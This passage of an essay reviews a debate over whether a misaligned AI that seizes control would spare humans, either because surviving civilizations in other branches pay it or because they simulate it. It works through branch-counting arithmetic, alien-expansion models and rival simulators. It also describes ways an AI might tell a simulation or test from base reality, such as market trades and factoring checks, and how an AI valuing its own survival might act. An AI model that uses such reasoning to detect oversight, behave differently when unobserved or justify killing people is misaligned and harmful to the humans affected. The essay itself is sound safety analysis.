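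Soares conceded more over time. In 2022 he told a commenter that surviving branches might give up some stars so that humans could have an asteroid in many of the lost ones, though he thought it looked "pretty dicey". Two years later, under Matolcsi's post, he objected that an AI would lose too much by accepting the proposal. He withdrew the objection after Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet, and agreed that this smaller request made the deal worthwhile for the AI. He also accepted a general rule. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth considering when 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than what the AI would lose by sparing people. If both fractions are a thousandth, the offer is worth a millionth of a universe.

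He still expected the effect to be small, and thought a sale of stored minds was more likely to matter. The 2022 essay had treated the whole idea as confused, but his disagreement with Greenblatt was now mostly about quantities, such as how many survivors there are and how much they would spend.

The 2025 supplement makes a similar jump between large and small amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares start with an AI that promises "some significant fraction of the universe's resources" in return for being allowed to grow, and conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even small quantities to keep a promise to humans. The jump weakens the argument less here, because if people can't tell who will keep a promise, an AI gains by breaking a small one just as it does by breaking a large one. But the argument covers only promises to the AI's own makers, and gives no reason for an AI to turn down payment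 from survivors who can check what it does.

Greenblatt's smaller claim also falls far short of guaranteeing safety. An AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on people might still kill a huge number of them while fighting for control, or because it is racing other misaligned AIs and can't risk slowing down. He thought it reasonably likely that such an AI would cause hundreds of millions of deaths in the conflict alone.

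### Rescue as a multiplier

Oliver Habryka strongly supported Soares's essay and had sent it to many people, but he agreed with Matolcsi that trade between branches could work. He described such trade as a "potential multiplier on our success" that doesn't change which outcomes are better than others.

His reasoning is that trade moves control from one branch to another without creating any. If humans succeed in 10% of the measure, they have that 10% to trade with, minus whatever the AIs take for the exchange. They can trade some of it for planets in the other 90%. If they succeed nowhere, they have nothing to trade. People who want a rescue should therefore try to make success more likely, as should people who don't believe in one. Habryka couldn't see how the argument would change what anyone should do today, so he didn't think working out the details was urgent.

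A rescue also wouldn't give people back the future they had lost. In Matolcsi's scheme, they keep Earth and the AI keeps almost everything else it can reach. Matolcsi agreed that this would still be a huge tragedy if more resources allow more good, and that people shouldn't become complacent about preventing it.

Habryka said he was assuming that the long-term effects of an action are what matter, and his conclusion depends on that assumption. For someone who mainly wants to stay alive, believing in rescue can change the best choice. As an invented example, suppose people can build advanced AI now with a 50% chance of success, or wait thirty years for a 90% chance. A forty-year-old has a 60% chance of living that long. The table shows this person's chance of living to see advanced AI and surviving it.

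| | Build now | Wait thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 50% | 54% |
| Rescue works in 80% of failures | 90% | 59% |

Waiting is slightly better for this person without a rescue, but building now is much better with one, even though building now makes humanity far more likely to lose nearly all of the universe. This may be part of why the two sides cared so much about how the subject was presented. Habryka thought refuting the arguments in Soares's essay mattered more than discussing Matolcsi's, because people were using the former to justify their current actions.

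### Whether a misaligned AI is better than none

In the 2010 comment described earlier, Nesov preferred a misaligned AI to a disaster that leaves no AI, because only an AI can trade. Here, believing in trade does change how the outcomes rank, because if trade is impossible, a universe full of paperclips and a dead planet seem about equally worthless.

Some arithmetic shows why Nesov applied this only where the chance of a friendly AI hardly changes. Give a friendly AI a value of 1, a dead world without any AI a value of 0, and a misaligned AI a small value u for what it adds through trade. Suppose a plan raises the chance of a misaligned AI by d and lowers the chance of a friendly AI by e, with the chance of a dead world making up the difference. The plan is worthwhile only if d × u is greater than e. If u is one millionth, a plan that raises the chance of a misaligned AI by ten percentage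 points can't lower the chance of a friendly one by more than one in ten million. The value of u also depends on human values having diminishing returns, as in cousin_it's deal, since otherwise the two AIs have little to gain from trade.

In the replies, one commenter suggested that a person who knew how to build a probably misaligned AI could keep one locked away, or be ready to write the code if some other disaster became certain. The commenter conceded that this could easily go wrong. Another problem raised was that a misaligned AI would spread and might harm nearby aliens who would otherwise have built a partly friendly AI of their own.

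Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks a takeover by misaligned AI would be worse than human extinction from, say, an engineered pandemic, because other primates or similar animals would probably evolve into an intelligent civilization. He would rather leave the future to them than to the AI. This doesn't quite contradict Nesov, who was comparing a misaligned AI with a world that never has any AI. But it makes Nesov's conclusion much harder to apply, because few disasters would permanently prevent another civilization from arising.

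### Saying that AI will kill everyone

Matolcsi ended his post by calling his argument a strong case against the claim that "The AI will kill literally everyone with more than 80% probability". He wanted people to stop making that claim or explain where he was wrong. Greenblatt agreed and hoped that they would be more careful.

Someone can be very pessimistic about alignment and still have trouble defending the 80% figure. If the chance of a takeover is 85%, which is what Greenblatt understood Soares to believe, everyone has to die in more than 94% of takeovers for the total to exceed 80%. A one-in-ten chance that the AI leaves some people alive, for any reason, brings the total down to 76.5%. Selling stored minds wouldn't lower the total, since the AI would still have killed everyone before the sale.

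Greenblatt objected partly to how Soares and Yudkowsky argued. He suggested that anyone who refutes bad arguments for a claim should say what the refutation leaves open, especially if better arguments for the claim are well known. He said Soares's 2022 essay and later posts by both men failed to do this. Habryka read the essay as making a narrower, correct point, that game theory gives no extra hope to people who expect alignment to fail everywhere. Matolcsi replied that most readers would take it to mean that no trade or simulation could save them or their families if alignment failed here, and he expected a poll to confirm this.

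Matolcsi was angrier about appeals to emotion. Soares and Yudkowsky had told people that AI would probably kill their children, yet one of Soares's objections to the rescue was that survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Matolcsi said he respected people who cared only about the total amount of good in the universe, but that they shouldn't talk about saving children if they wouldn't give up a hundred-millionth of their resources to do it.

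Soares answered that he was often happy to add that aliens might buy people's stored minds, but he objected to having to add it every time. He compared this to having to mention an exotic theory on which nobody can really die whenever he tells people that seatbelts reduce their chance of dying in a crash. The comparison works well for stored minds, because people ordinarily call it death when an AI destroys someone's body and keeps a scan. It works less well for Matolcsi's proposal, in which the AI would leave people living on Earth.

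As an alternative, Matolcsi quoted Christiano's view that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't. Greenblatt proposed similar wording. Habryka found it far too mild because he considered the loss of humanity's whole future vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people. He compared those deaths to a few decades of population growth. He thought most people would agree, including those with no interest in unusual moral theories.

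Greenblatt then offered to say that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future and probably kill billions. He also suggested comparing it to conquest by aliens whose values people might not recognize. But he doubted that most people care about the size of the future the way Habryka described. He suspected that many people wouldn't consider it an extremely bad outcome if an AI took over and eventually left humans in control of the solar system.

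## How many survivors there are to pay

Only surviving civilizations can pay an AI to spare anyone, so any rescue by payment depends on their share of the measure. Matolcsi's argument works unless that share is astronomically small. Soares thinks the share held by surviving humans may well be that small, even if people today have a fair chance of success.

### Confidence and branches

A fair chance of success doesn't imply survival in a fair share of branches. In the comments under his 2022 essay, Soares guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined" and that people don't know which way. By analogy, he thought there was more than a one in a billion chance that something can break the light speed limit, but he didn't conclude that one in every billion photons does.

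Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, and that humans then survive in 99% of branches. Otherwise it is hard, and they survive in one branch in a trillion. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then about 20%, but more than 99% of the expected deaths come from the hard case, where there are a trillion lost branches for every surviving one. In the easy case, survivors could pay for the few lost branches at negligible expense. An AI in the hard case has almost nobody to trade with, unless it also gives weight to partners who might have existed but don't, as some versions of the insurance agreement require.

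People could change this to some extent by letting quantum coin tosses decide what they do. One suggestion on LessWrong is that civilizations should choose their strategies at random, so that at least a few branches choose one that works. Suppose people have two plans, exactly one of which would succeed, and can't tell which. If they pick one themselves, humans survive in every branch or in none. If they toss a quantum coin, humans survive in half the branches whichever plan is the right one. The chance of success is 50% either way, but the coin toss guarantees that there are survivors who can pay to rescue humans in the other half. Tossing a coin doesn't help if neither plan would work.

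### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares also gave a rough calculation of how quickly survivors can run out of money. Each quantum event with even odds divides the measure in half. If humans survive only where 75 such events all go the right way, survivors hold 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure, or about 3 parts in 10²³. On his estimate of 2⁷⁵ stars in a universe, survivors who gave away everything they owned could offer the AIs in the lost branches

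2⁻⁷⁵ × 2⁷⁵ = 1 star

each. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of events.

| Events that must go the right way | Survivors' share of the measure | What all their resources would buy for each lost branch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 4 × 10¹⁹ stars |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 35 trillion stars |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 34 million stars |
| 75 | 3 in 10²³ | one star |
| 93 | 1 in 10²⁸ | slightly more than the mass of the Earth |

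The calculation assumes that only one combination of events leads to success. If others do too, their shares add up, and a thousand equally likely combinations would offset about ten events. Soares said he had no idea how many combinations there might be.

He later explained that he chose 75 because it is the point at which survivors no longer have enough to buy a star, and that he never meant it as an estimate. He guessed that, for people who die, the branches containing survivors they would regard as themselves have far less than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure. As a very rough rule, he suggested that saving a population that comes nowhere near solving alignment would take about as many lucky events as the number of bits needed to specify a friendly AI, given what those people already know.

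Matolcsi thought it very unlikely that people would solve alignment in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches or fewer, because the world seems too chaotic. For instance, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt the production of AI chips while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to allow experiments with designer babies, and the experiments succeed. Many such events affect whether people solve alignment, and they don't all depend on how hard the computer science is.

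### If one person's work can matter

Matolcsi also thought Soares's numbers were inconsistent with his career. Quantum events before Soares's birth determined that his parents had him and not another child, so if all the quantum events of the past fifty years can change humanity's chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, his life's work can't change it by more than that. He would then do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria, since it is fairly easy to calculate how many years of life they save.

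Greenblatt put numbers on this argument. He assumed that Soares was 35 and that the risk of takeover would be at least one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed, since with a much smaller effect Soares should perhaps be doing other work. One quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone as useful as Soares was born. A single bit of randomness at that time can therefore change the risk by at least one in 10 billion, and 75 bits should change it by more. Humans whose branch split off then would also have a reason to pay, because many people now over 50 were already alive at the split and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt guessed that they would care at least a tenth as much as if there had been no split.

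For a split ten years ago, he used a smaller piece of luck. About ten bits of randomness might change the weather, or which children are born, in a way that saves Soares from an illness and gives him one more week of work. In a career of twenty years, this is worth about

1/52 × 1/20 × 1/10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

Based on Soares's estimate of the number of stars, survivors with one ten-billionth of the measure could offer each lost branch up to 4 trillion stars. With one part in 10 trillion, they could offer 4 billion. These figures are minimums because each includes only one person's contribution. But Greenblatt admitted that one surviving branch in 10 billion is "rough from a trade perspective". If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, those survivors can't meet the price condition even by giving away everything.

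Soares answered that a person in a fully deterministic universe would still have reason to try to save it, as long as they didn't know how things would turn out. He agreed that his choices matter only in worlds where the chance of survival depends on them. He thought some plausible worlds are like that, and said those worlds motivate him to act.

This seems to be a good answer. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the outcome is close enough for Soares's career to save one branch in 10 million. In every other case the outcome is settled, and his work changes almost nothing. On average he still lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the close case. If the outcome is settled and humans lose, survivors could hold 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the measure and Soares would have just as much reason to do his work. Greenblatt acknowledged this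 difficulty, calling the argument "a bit messy" because it averages over facts of logic when it should be about quantum branches.

So the argument shows that people who work on AI safety should think there is some chance of a close contest, but not that there are many survivors when humans lose. Matolcsi's examples of chaos are better evidence of many survivors, because they apply even if alignment is very hard. Another commenter pointed out that someone might work on alignment for the same reason people vote, which is that many people acting together can make a difference even if no single career does.

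### How long ago the branches split

Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Soares had written about branches that split off at "the last minute", and Matolcsi took this to mean the last sixty seconds. He agreed that nothing could be done by then. But he expected most branches that split off on the day he was writing to contain someone with his memories and ID card two years later, and he would regard that person as himself. Soares had chosen the phrase because it could refer to any length of time.

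When they had cleared this up, Soares's position depended heavily on the date:

- For a split fifty years ago, he thought 75 events would very likely be enough to save an Earth that is otherwise doomed. Different people would be born, and 75 bits allow for "a lot of population rerolls".
- For a split today, his best guess was that it would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.
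- For a split after people can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming toward them, he thought 75 would very likely not be enough. This was the case he had originally meant when he said that survivors would be rarer than 2⁻⁷⁵.

He didn't know when it becomes too late. It might be weeks, months or years before the end, but he doubted it was decades. He also didn't know how much luck it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and had just the right influence on the culture that followed. He said his view didn't depend on this whole question.

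Matolcsi doubted that there could be such a sharp difference between years and decades. He thought there was at least a 0.1% chance each year that someone as important to the work as Soares would die, fall seriously ill or lose their career to a scandal. Smaller pieces of luck, such as losing a few weeks to an illness, vary continuously. A year from now, a branch luckier than 90% of the others should therefore contain at least 0.01 years more of work like Soares's than a typical branch. If only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches succeed, the success rate among the luckiest tenth can be at most ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi concluded that a full year of Soares's work could lower the risk by no more than 2⁻⁶², about 2 parts in 10¹⁹. He conceded that this might still be worth doing because the stakes are so high, but thought that at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it would be better to work on malaria. Soares can give the same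 answer as before, that he expects his work to matter only in worlds where the outcome is less settled.

Matolcsi's scheme only requires civilizations similar enough to ours that his own willingness to pay is evidence of theirs. They don't have to have split off from ours recently, and he sees no reason to start counting from the present rather than from 200 years ago. He asked whether, if humanity's chance of survival was one in a million forty years ago, he should simply plead with people over 40 to promise that they will pay.

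### Closeness and number

Including populations that split off earlier adds more survivors, but Soares expects them to have many other doomed populations to help. For example, humans who split off a few generations ago survive more often than the victims' near twins, but they may use their resources to help versions of themselves that narrowly failed to survive.

Matolcsi replied that a larger group has more lost branches to save but also more surviving branches to pay for them, so only the ratio of the two matters. This is correct if survivors treat all victims in the group alike. If one branch in a thousand survives, each survivor has 999 lost branches to pay for, whether the group contains a thousand branches or a trillion. Soares's worry applies if survivors favor those closest to them, or if they can't tell whom they are supposed to save.

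Soares gave an example in which one branch in a billion is like dath ilan, the better-coordinated fictional Earth, and survives, while the rest are like Earth and die. Each surviving branch could toss thirty quantum coins to pick one of about a billion lost civilizations, then spend a millionth of its resources on saving it. Together, the survivors would cover every lost civilization. Soares calculated that each would get a quintillionth of a universe, or about 40,000 stars. His figures actually multiply out to a quadrillionth, or about 40 million stars, but either amount would be plenty for a planet.

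Soares then objected that survivors can't pick from a list of civilizations that really died. They can only pick from those that seem plausible to them, and most of these might have almost no measure. He compared the real ones to thin, wiggly curves drawn all over a disk. It is easy to choose a random point on the disk, but much harder to choose one that lies on a curve. He guessed that even after spending the resources of whole stars on the problem, a distant human branch might still be short of the truth by fifty bits or more. It would then direct only 2⁻⁵⁰ of its payments to civilizations that existed. If one such branch in a billion survives, which costs another thirty bits, all its resources would buy each lost branch

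2⁻³⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2⁷⁵ = 2⁻⁵ stars,

or about a thirtieth of a star. He thought the shortfall could easily be a thousand bits, in which case survivors could buy practically nothing.

The commenter avturchin thought these mistakes would cancel out across branches, as they do in the scheme for filling in missing details of the dead at random. So he would ignore the branch counting and use the chance that anyone builds an aligned AI, which he put at 10%, give or take a factor of ten. Expecting the mistakes to cancel is reasonable if the wrong models match civilizations that exist, which Soares doubted. Using the 10% treats avturchin's confidence that someone will build an aligned AI as if it were the share of branches in which someone does.

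Soares later withdrew the objection about finding real civilizations, after discussing it privately with Matolcsi. One reason was that survivors might not have to guess. They could look for life evolving in their own territory and wait until one of those civilizations was about to launch a misaligned AI, which would give them a real example. Such life may not exist within reach, and survivors may not be able to hide from it without using a lot of resources, but Soares accepted that the possibility was enough for Matolcsi's argument. The preference for close relatives remains, as does the rarity of survivors among them.

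### The share held by evolved life

Greenblatt's estimates for evolved life as a whole are much higher. His first guess was that it ends up controlling about 50% of all resources, and he thought his conclusion would hold even if the share were one in a thousand. He meant the 1% he used with Soares to be conservative. Soares accepted that figure for life in general but not for humans alone, even counting branches from the last 12,000 years, because he thought the reasons for failure were closely connected to the course of recorded history.

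If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, the price condition gives the fraction that survivors have to offer:

| Survivors' share of the measure | Fraction of their resources they must offer |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 billionth |
| 1% | about 100 billionths |
| 0.1% | about 1 millionth |
| 1 in a billion | practically everything |

The first three rows differ by a factor of a thousand, but the payment is tiny in all of them. Whether evolved life holds half of everything or a thousandth therefore matters much less than whether humans have to rely on their own branches. But Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and the true share could lie far outside this range if alien civilizations tend to fail for the same reasons.

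### Aliens within reach

Survivors who pay from another universe can be any distance away. Those who would buy stored minds from the AI have to meet it, so the distance between expanding civilizations matters. Published research on this distance starts from the observation that no such civilization has reached Earth.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilizations that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. They call these civilizations "loud" or "grabby". Their model has three parameters:

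1. The first describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If evolution has to pass n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has finished by time T grows as Tⁿ. The history of life on Earth suggests that n is somewhere between 3 and 12, and they use 6 as a middle value.
2. The second is how often loud civilizations appear. They estimate this by treating the present date as a typical time for one to begin.
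3. The third is how fast they expand. Slow ones would look large in our sky long before they arrived. Since astronomers see none, any that exist probably expand very fast.

The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. If advanced life must evolve through several hard steps, most of it should arise much later, on planets around long-lived stars. But if loud civilizations soon fill the universe, life like ours can only appear before then. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

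*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a simpler model and doesn't try to explain why humans are early. In this model, self-reproducing probes, or anything else that spreads, start at random places and expand at a constant speed. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and the first ones set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled at least half the universe by now if they arose more than about once per million galaxies. They would have filled more than 99.9% of it if at least one star in about 10¹⁶ had produced them. Near the speed of light, once per billion galaxies is enough to fill half.

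If neighboring galaxies are about five million light years apart, a cube holding a million galaxies is roughly 500 million light years across, and one holding a billion is roughly 5 billion. The territories that Hanson and colleagues predict would be between about 230 million and 1.6 billion light years across. These distances are all consistent with Matolcsi's estimate that the nearest expansionist aliens are at least 100 million light years away, but they suggest that the estimate may be low.

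An empty sky is only weak evidence against civilizations that expand almost as fast as light, because the first sign of them arrives only shortly before they do. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), the expected number of visible civilizations, excluding any that would already have reached us, contains the factor 1 − v³, where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light the factor is 0.875, but at 99% it is only 0.03. So when an AI decides whether to keep its makers' brain scans, civilizations it can't see could already be on their way.

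None of these models separates survivors from misaligned AIs. A paperclip maximizer that has killed its makers and is spreading through space counts as a loud civilization by Hanson and colleagues' definition. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) comes closer to the question, with a parameter q for the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand through space. The rate at which expanding civilizations appear is the rate at which civilizations reach our stage multiplied by q, so the same rate could come from many civilizations reaching our stage with a small q, or from few with a large q. Even if we knew q, we would not know how many of the expanding civilizations had kept their AI aligned.

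The chance of a sale depends on how many of the AI's neighbors are survivors. Suppose its territory eventually borders ten others, and each has the same independent chance of belonging to a civilization that kept control of its AI. If that chance is 50%, the AI is almost certain to meet at least one survivor. At 1%, its chance of meeting one is about 10%, and at 0.1%, about 1%. Storing brain scans takes so few resources that even a 1% chance of meeting a survivor could make it worthwhile, provided that survivors want to buy them. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, the AI may have to keep the scans for a billion years or more before it finds out whether there is a buyer.

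## Whether the AI would believe the offer and accept it

Survivors can have plenty to offer and still save nobody, because an AI that has just taken over must decide whether to spare its makers before it has any sign that survivors exist. In the simulation scheme, it also has to take seriously the idea that its world might be a simulation, while without simulations it has to trust its own predictions about civilizations it will never meet.

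### Telling a simulation from base reality

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers a plan to train a young AI in ever more complex simulated worlds, so that it is never sure when it has reached the real one. He thinks the AI will be sure, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could build and is the first world that properly explains how the AI came to exist.

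The AI could also run tests. It could make superhumanly good trades on the stock market and watch how prices respond, which Soares suspects nobody could fake without simulating the brains of the other traders. Or it could use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, multiplying two large primes takes almost no time, but recovering them from their product can take an enormous amount of computing. If the AI's computers return the right primes for a large enough product, something must have carried out that computation.

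Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that people could build today. But the simulators he has in mind control galaxies, so they could supply more computing power than a young AI could use on one planet. They could also interfere with its senses and even its thinking. The AI doesn't know what forms of computing exist outside, or whether the outside world has the same physics, so it can't tell how much computing would be too much for simulators to fake. Turchin adds that simulations can be nested, and an AI can't know how many levels are above it.

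*Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists ways Nelson's deterrence scheme could fail. A reader called gwern pointed out to Nelson that an AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to find out whether its world had a limit. This would defeat the scheme if the simulators could neither fake the result nor deter the AI from trying.

Matolcsi's rule against testing is a deterrent of this kind. The simulators stop any AI they see running tests and give it no planets. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, the reward is ten planets, and sparing people uses one. Compared with accepting the offer without testing, testing first gains the AI one planet in base reality and loses it ten in a simulation, an average loss of 4.5 planets. Refusing outright would have the same result, so an AI that finds the offer worthwhile has no reason to test first.

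The rule doesn't help with evidence that the AI comes across without looking for it, and the simulators' ethics might supply some. Matolcsi insists that every being survivors create should end up glad that it exists. An AI might be constantly miserable because so little of the universe is paperclips, yet not want to be switched off. It could reason that people with this principle would never have created it, so it must be in base reality and can safely kill everyone. Matolcsi would keep the principle anyway, partly because he thinks such an AI is unlikely.

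### Not knowing which AI to pay

In the comments under his essay, Soares pointed out that misaligned AIs won't all want paperclips. Perhaps 1% of human branches survive, 1% fill with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. Survivors would struggle to work out what killed the people in the other branches, and would have many kinds of AI to compensate.

The reply described earlier is that each surviving civilization can pick one goal at random, as long as survivors pick each goal about as often as it arises. The price condition shows how much accuracy this requires. Suppose AIs with a certain goal hold a share a of the failed worlds, and survivors direct a share b of their payments to AIs with that goal. Those AIs come out ahead if

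p × f × b > (1 − p) × c × a,

where, as before, p is the survivors' share of the measure, f is the fraction of their resources they offer and c is the fraction an AI gives up by sparing people. If survivors get the frequency right, a and b are equal and cancel out. If they pick the goal a thousand times too rarely, they must offer a thousand times as much.

If survivors have 1% of the measure and AIs give up a billionth of their resources, survivors have to offer just over 99 billionths of what they own with perfect sampling, or about one ten-thousandth with a thousandfold error. Survivors can therefore be badly wrong about how often each goal arises and still make the offer, but an error of a factor of a trillion would require them to offer more than they own.

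Matolcsi thinks the objection barely applies to his scheme, because the simulators are simulating a particular AI and can see what it wants. That settles how to reward the simulated AI, but an AI in base reality still has to believe that survivors simulate AIs in its position often enough for the offer to matter.

A simulated AI might also want to do something cruel with its ten planets, which raises the question of whether survivors should support such a goal at all. Matolcsi would then look for a substitute that the AI considers just as good. For example, an AI that loves hunting foxes might get 30 planets instead of ten, but only with robot foxes that feel nothing. He accepts that some AIs may want things that have no substitute. Such an AI would expect to get nothing by cooperating, and might destroy Earth even if it believed it was in a simulation.

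### The entropy argument

Soares's more fundamental objection was that survivors might simulate worlds that never occur. As the previous section described, this could waste their payments. In the simulation scheme, it might also let an AI work out that it is real.

Imagine that 1,024 histories look equally plausible to the survivors, but physics produces only one of them, number 417. Each surviving civilization picks a history at random and simulates it, so only one in 1,024 picks number 417. An AI in that history that knew the history was real could almost ignore the survivors. Each time the number of plausible histories doubles, the survivors' offer is worth half as much. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, one for each doubling, so the survivors here lack ten bits of information about which history is real.

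Soares compared the survivors' problem to guessing the positions of the particles in a gas that was compressed into one corner of a chamber and has since spread out. You could easily describe an arrangement of particles that looks right for the gas as it is now, but if you ran time backward from that arrangement, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner. Starting with a guess about the gas ten minutes earlier hardly helps. You would have to start with the gas in the corner, which for a simulated world means starting with the Big Bang.

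Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the survivors. Suppose it can't tell which of the 1,024 histories physics produces either, and it finds itself in number 417. If it is in base reality, there was a 1 in 1,024 chance that the history would be number 417. If it is in a simulation, there was a 1 in 1,024 chance that the simulators would pick that number. By Bayes' rule, the AI should multiply its earlier odds of being in a simulation by

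(chance that simulators pick this history) / (chance that physics produces it).

Here the two chances are equal, so the odds don't change. If the AI could work out that physics produces only number 417, the second chance would be 1, and its odds of being in a simulation would fall by a factor of 1,024.

Soares thought the AI could be confident without any such calculation. A mind smaller than the universe can't rerun the universe to check that its surroundings grew out of the Big Bang, so it assumes they did because this is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees. The commenter dxu expressed this in terms of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that gives more weight to shorter programs. A program that places the AI in base reality computes the quantum history of the universe and picks out a spot in it. A program that places the AI in a simulation does the same to find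 the simulators, then also picks out the simulation. If the simulators could have run any of 2ᴺ simulations, Soares argued, specifying which one they ran takes N extra bits.

Matolcsi replied that it should take about as many bits to point to a server on a distant planet as to point to Earth. This seems right if the simulators choose histories in roughly the proportions that physics does. The program for base reality also needs bits to single out one history in the branching universe, so the number of histories the simulators choose from doesn't matter. The simulation becomes less likely only as they choose more histories that physics never produces.

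By this point, neither man expected to persuade the other. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on which of them a panel of judges would favor, and Soares agreed. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind, so they never needed the judges.

He conceded that the simulators' choices don't have to be more spread out than physics in any way that matters. However uncertain the simulators feel, they run their simulations in a branch with plenty of measure. They could also use real alien life as their sample, as described earlier. AIs should accept the offer even if the simulators' guesses were far too spread out, as long as the simulations are convincing and an AI can't predict a difference between what simulated and real AIs want.

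Matolcsi still wanted survivors to run their own simulations, alongside any rescues of nearby aliens. This would give some protection to people whose AI eventually discovers that no friendly aliens are within reach.

The concession did not satisfy dxu, who argued that if most of the histories simulators consider never happen anywhere, most of their simulations should differ from real histories in some way. An ideal reasoner would therefore expect a simulated world to look noticeably different from a real one. If it found itself in a history that physics does produce, it should conclude that it is probably not in a simulation. Soares agreed that this makes it hard even for one superintelligence to fool another, and that survivors who couldn't do it would lose most of their buying power. They might block the AI's internal checks, but that would make a trade harder and come close to being a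 threat. He thought the point was moot, though, since the survivors could still use nearby aliens, whose history is real.

The objection is strong against an ideal reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, but no computer can carry out that procedure. An AI can use this evidence only if it can tell which histories physics produces. Matolcsi's scheme needs the AI to commit when it is smart enough to take over the world but not yet smart enough to do this. Nobody in the discussion estimated how long that stage would last.

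### Rival simulators

An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation also has to guess who is running the simulation. Soares asks in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* why the simulators would reward the AI for being nice to people. They might equally reward it for being good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews.

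Matolcsi thinks the AI can estimate who might be simulating it by asking who would want to simulate Earth at the moment when people build advanced AI. The obvious candidates are the descendants of those people and the misaligned AIs that replaced humans elsewhere. The descendants have at least as much reason to do it as the misaligned AIs, so the AI should think its simulators are at least as likely to be friendly to humans as humans are to end up in control. Matolcsi admits that the AI might discover so many other reasons to simulate Earth that it gives up guessing and does what it already wanted to do, but he considers this unlikely.

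A misaligned AI could also run simulations to reassure its younger self. "Two can play this game," the commenter Lucius Bushnaq wrote. After taking over, it could run cheap simulations in which young AIs kill their makers and nothing bad happens to them. If survivors hold a small share p of the measure and each runs s simulations, the AI needs about

p × s / e

simulations to reduce its younger self's credence in human simulators to e. With p at 0.1%, a million simulations per surviving civilization and e at 1%, it needs only 100,000, a tenth as many as each surviving civilization runs.

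This doesn't help the AI much if it wants paperclips. In the example, its younger self now sees a 1% chance of earning ten planets by sparing people, which is worth a tenth of a planet on average. But the extra simulations have also cut the chance that the younger self is in base reality, where sparing people would use up a planet, to about one in 100,000. Sparing people is still by far the better choice, because the new simulations shrink both chances by the same factor.

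The older AI would have to offer its younger self more than the survivors do, and Matolcsi replied that providing rewards takes far more resources than running simulations. It can't win over its younger self with its own planets, since both want paperclips and those planets would become paperclips anyway.

An AI that cares about its own survival might be harder to influence. Matolcsi concedes that it could conquer the universe, recreate its early life many times and give every copy eternal success. He says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he expects even this AI to leave people alive, because doing so takes few resources and noticeably improves its chances if humans are running the simulation.

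Species other than humans might also have descendants that build a friendly AI. One commenter imagined history restarting from the Triassic, when the ancestors of crocodiles were common. Suppose their descendants would build a friendly AI in 20% of branches, and humans in only 0.01%. If each successful civilization ran the same number of simulations, crocodile descendants would run 2,000 for every one run by humans. A clever AI might therefore commit itself to working out what the largest group of simulators wanted.

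Matolcsi doubted that these simulators would care much about a struggle between humans and their AI. The human survivors would include people who had lived through the arrival of advanced AI and remembered being afraid for their families, whereas no crow 50 million years ago hoped that its descendants would reward primates for treating crows well. Simulators also compete only if they want incompatible things. An AI could leave both people and crocodiles alone on the same planet and collect both rewards. The dangerous rivals are those who would reward it for killing people or using Earth for something else.

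Michael Vassar, commenting on Nelson's 2007 list, raised a problem that no finite offer can solve. An AI might see a tiny chance of an infinite gain available only in base reality. If it multiplies probabilities by values in the usual way, that gain outweighs any number of planets, and the AI acts as if it were in base reality. If the infinite gain instead depended on being in some unlikely kind of simulation, the AI would serve the simulators who run it. Neither can happen if the AI's goals limit how good an outcome can be.

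### When the number of copies matters

Running more simulations of an AI makes each copy more confident that it is in one, but doesn't create any paperclips. Soares describes a plan in which people ask the AI for half the universe, then use part of that half to run a vast number of copies and reward them for cooperating. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% by agreeing and the whole universe by refusing, so a paperclip maximizer refuses however many copies there would be.

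Matolcsi agrees that this plan would fail. In his own scheme, the reward comes from worlds where people solved alignment without the AI's help. He would run many simulations mainly to influence AIs that don't decide solely by the total reward.

Oliver Habryka thought this was a poor reason to run them. Matolcsi had suggested that many people use causal decision theory, but Habryka doubted this because of how people respond to threats. He also expected mature superintelligences to retaliate against any attempt to fool a young one. Matolcsi answered that he didn't want to fool anyone into acting against their own interests.

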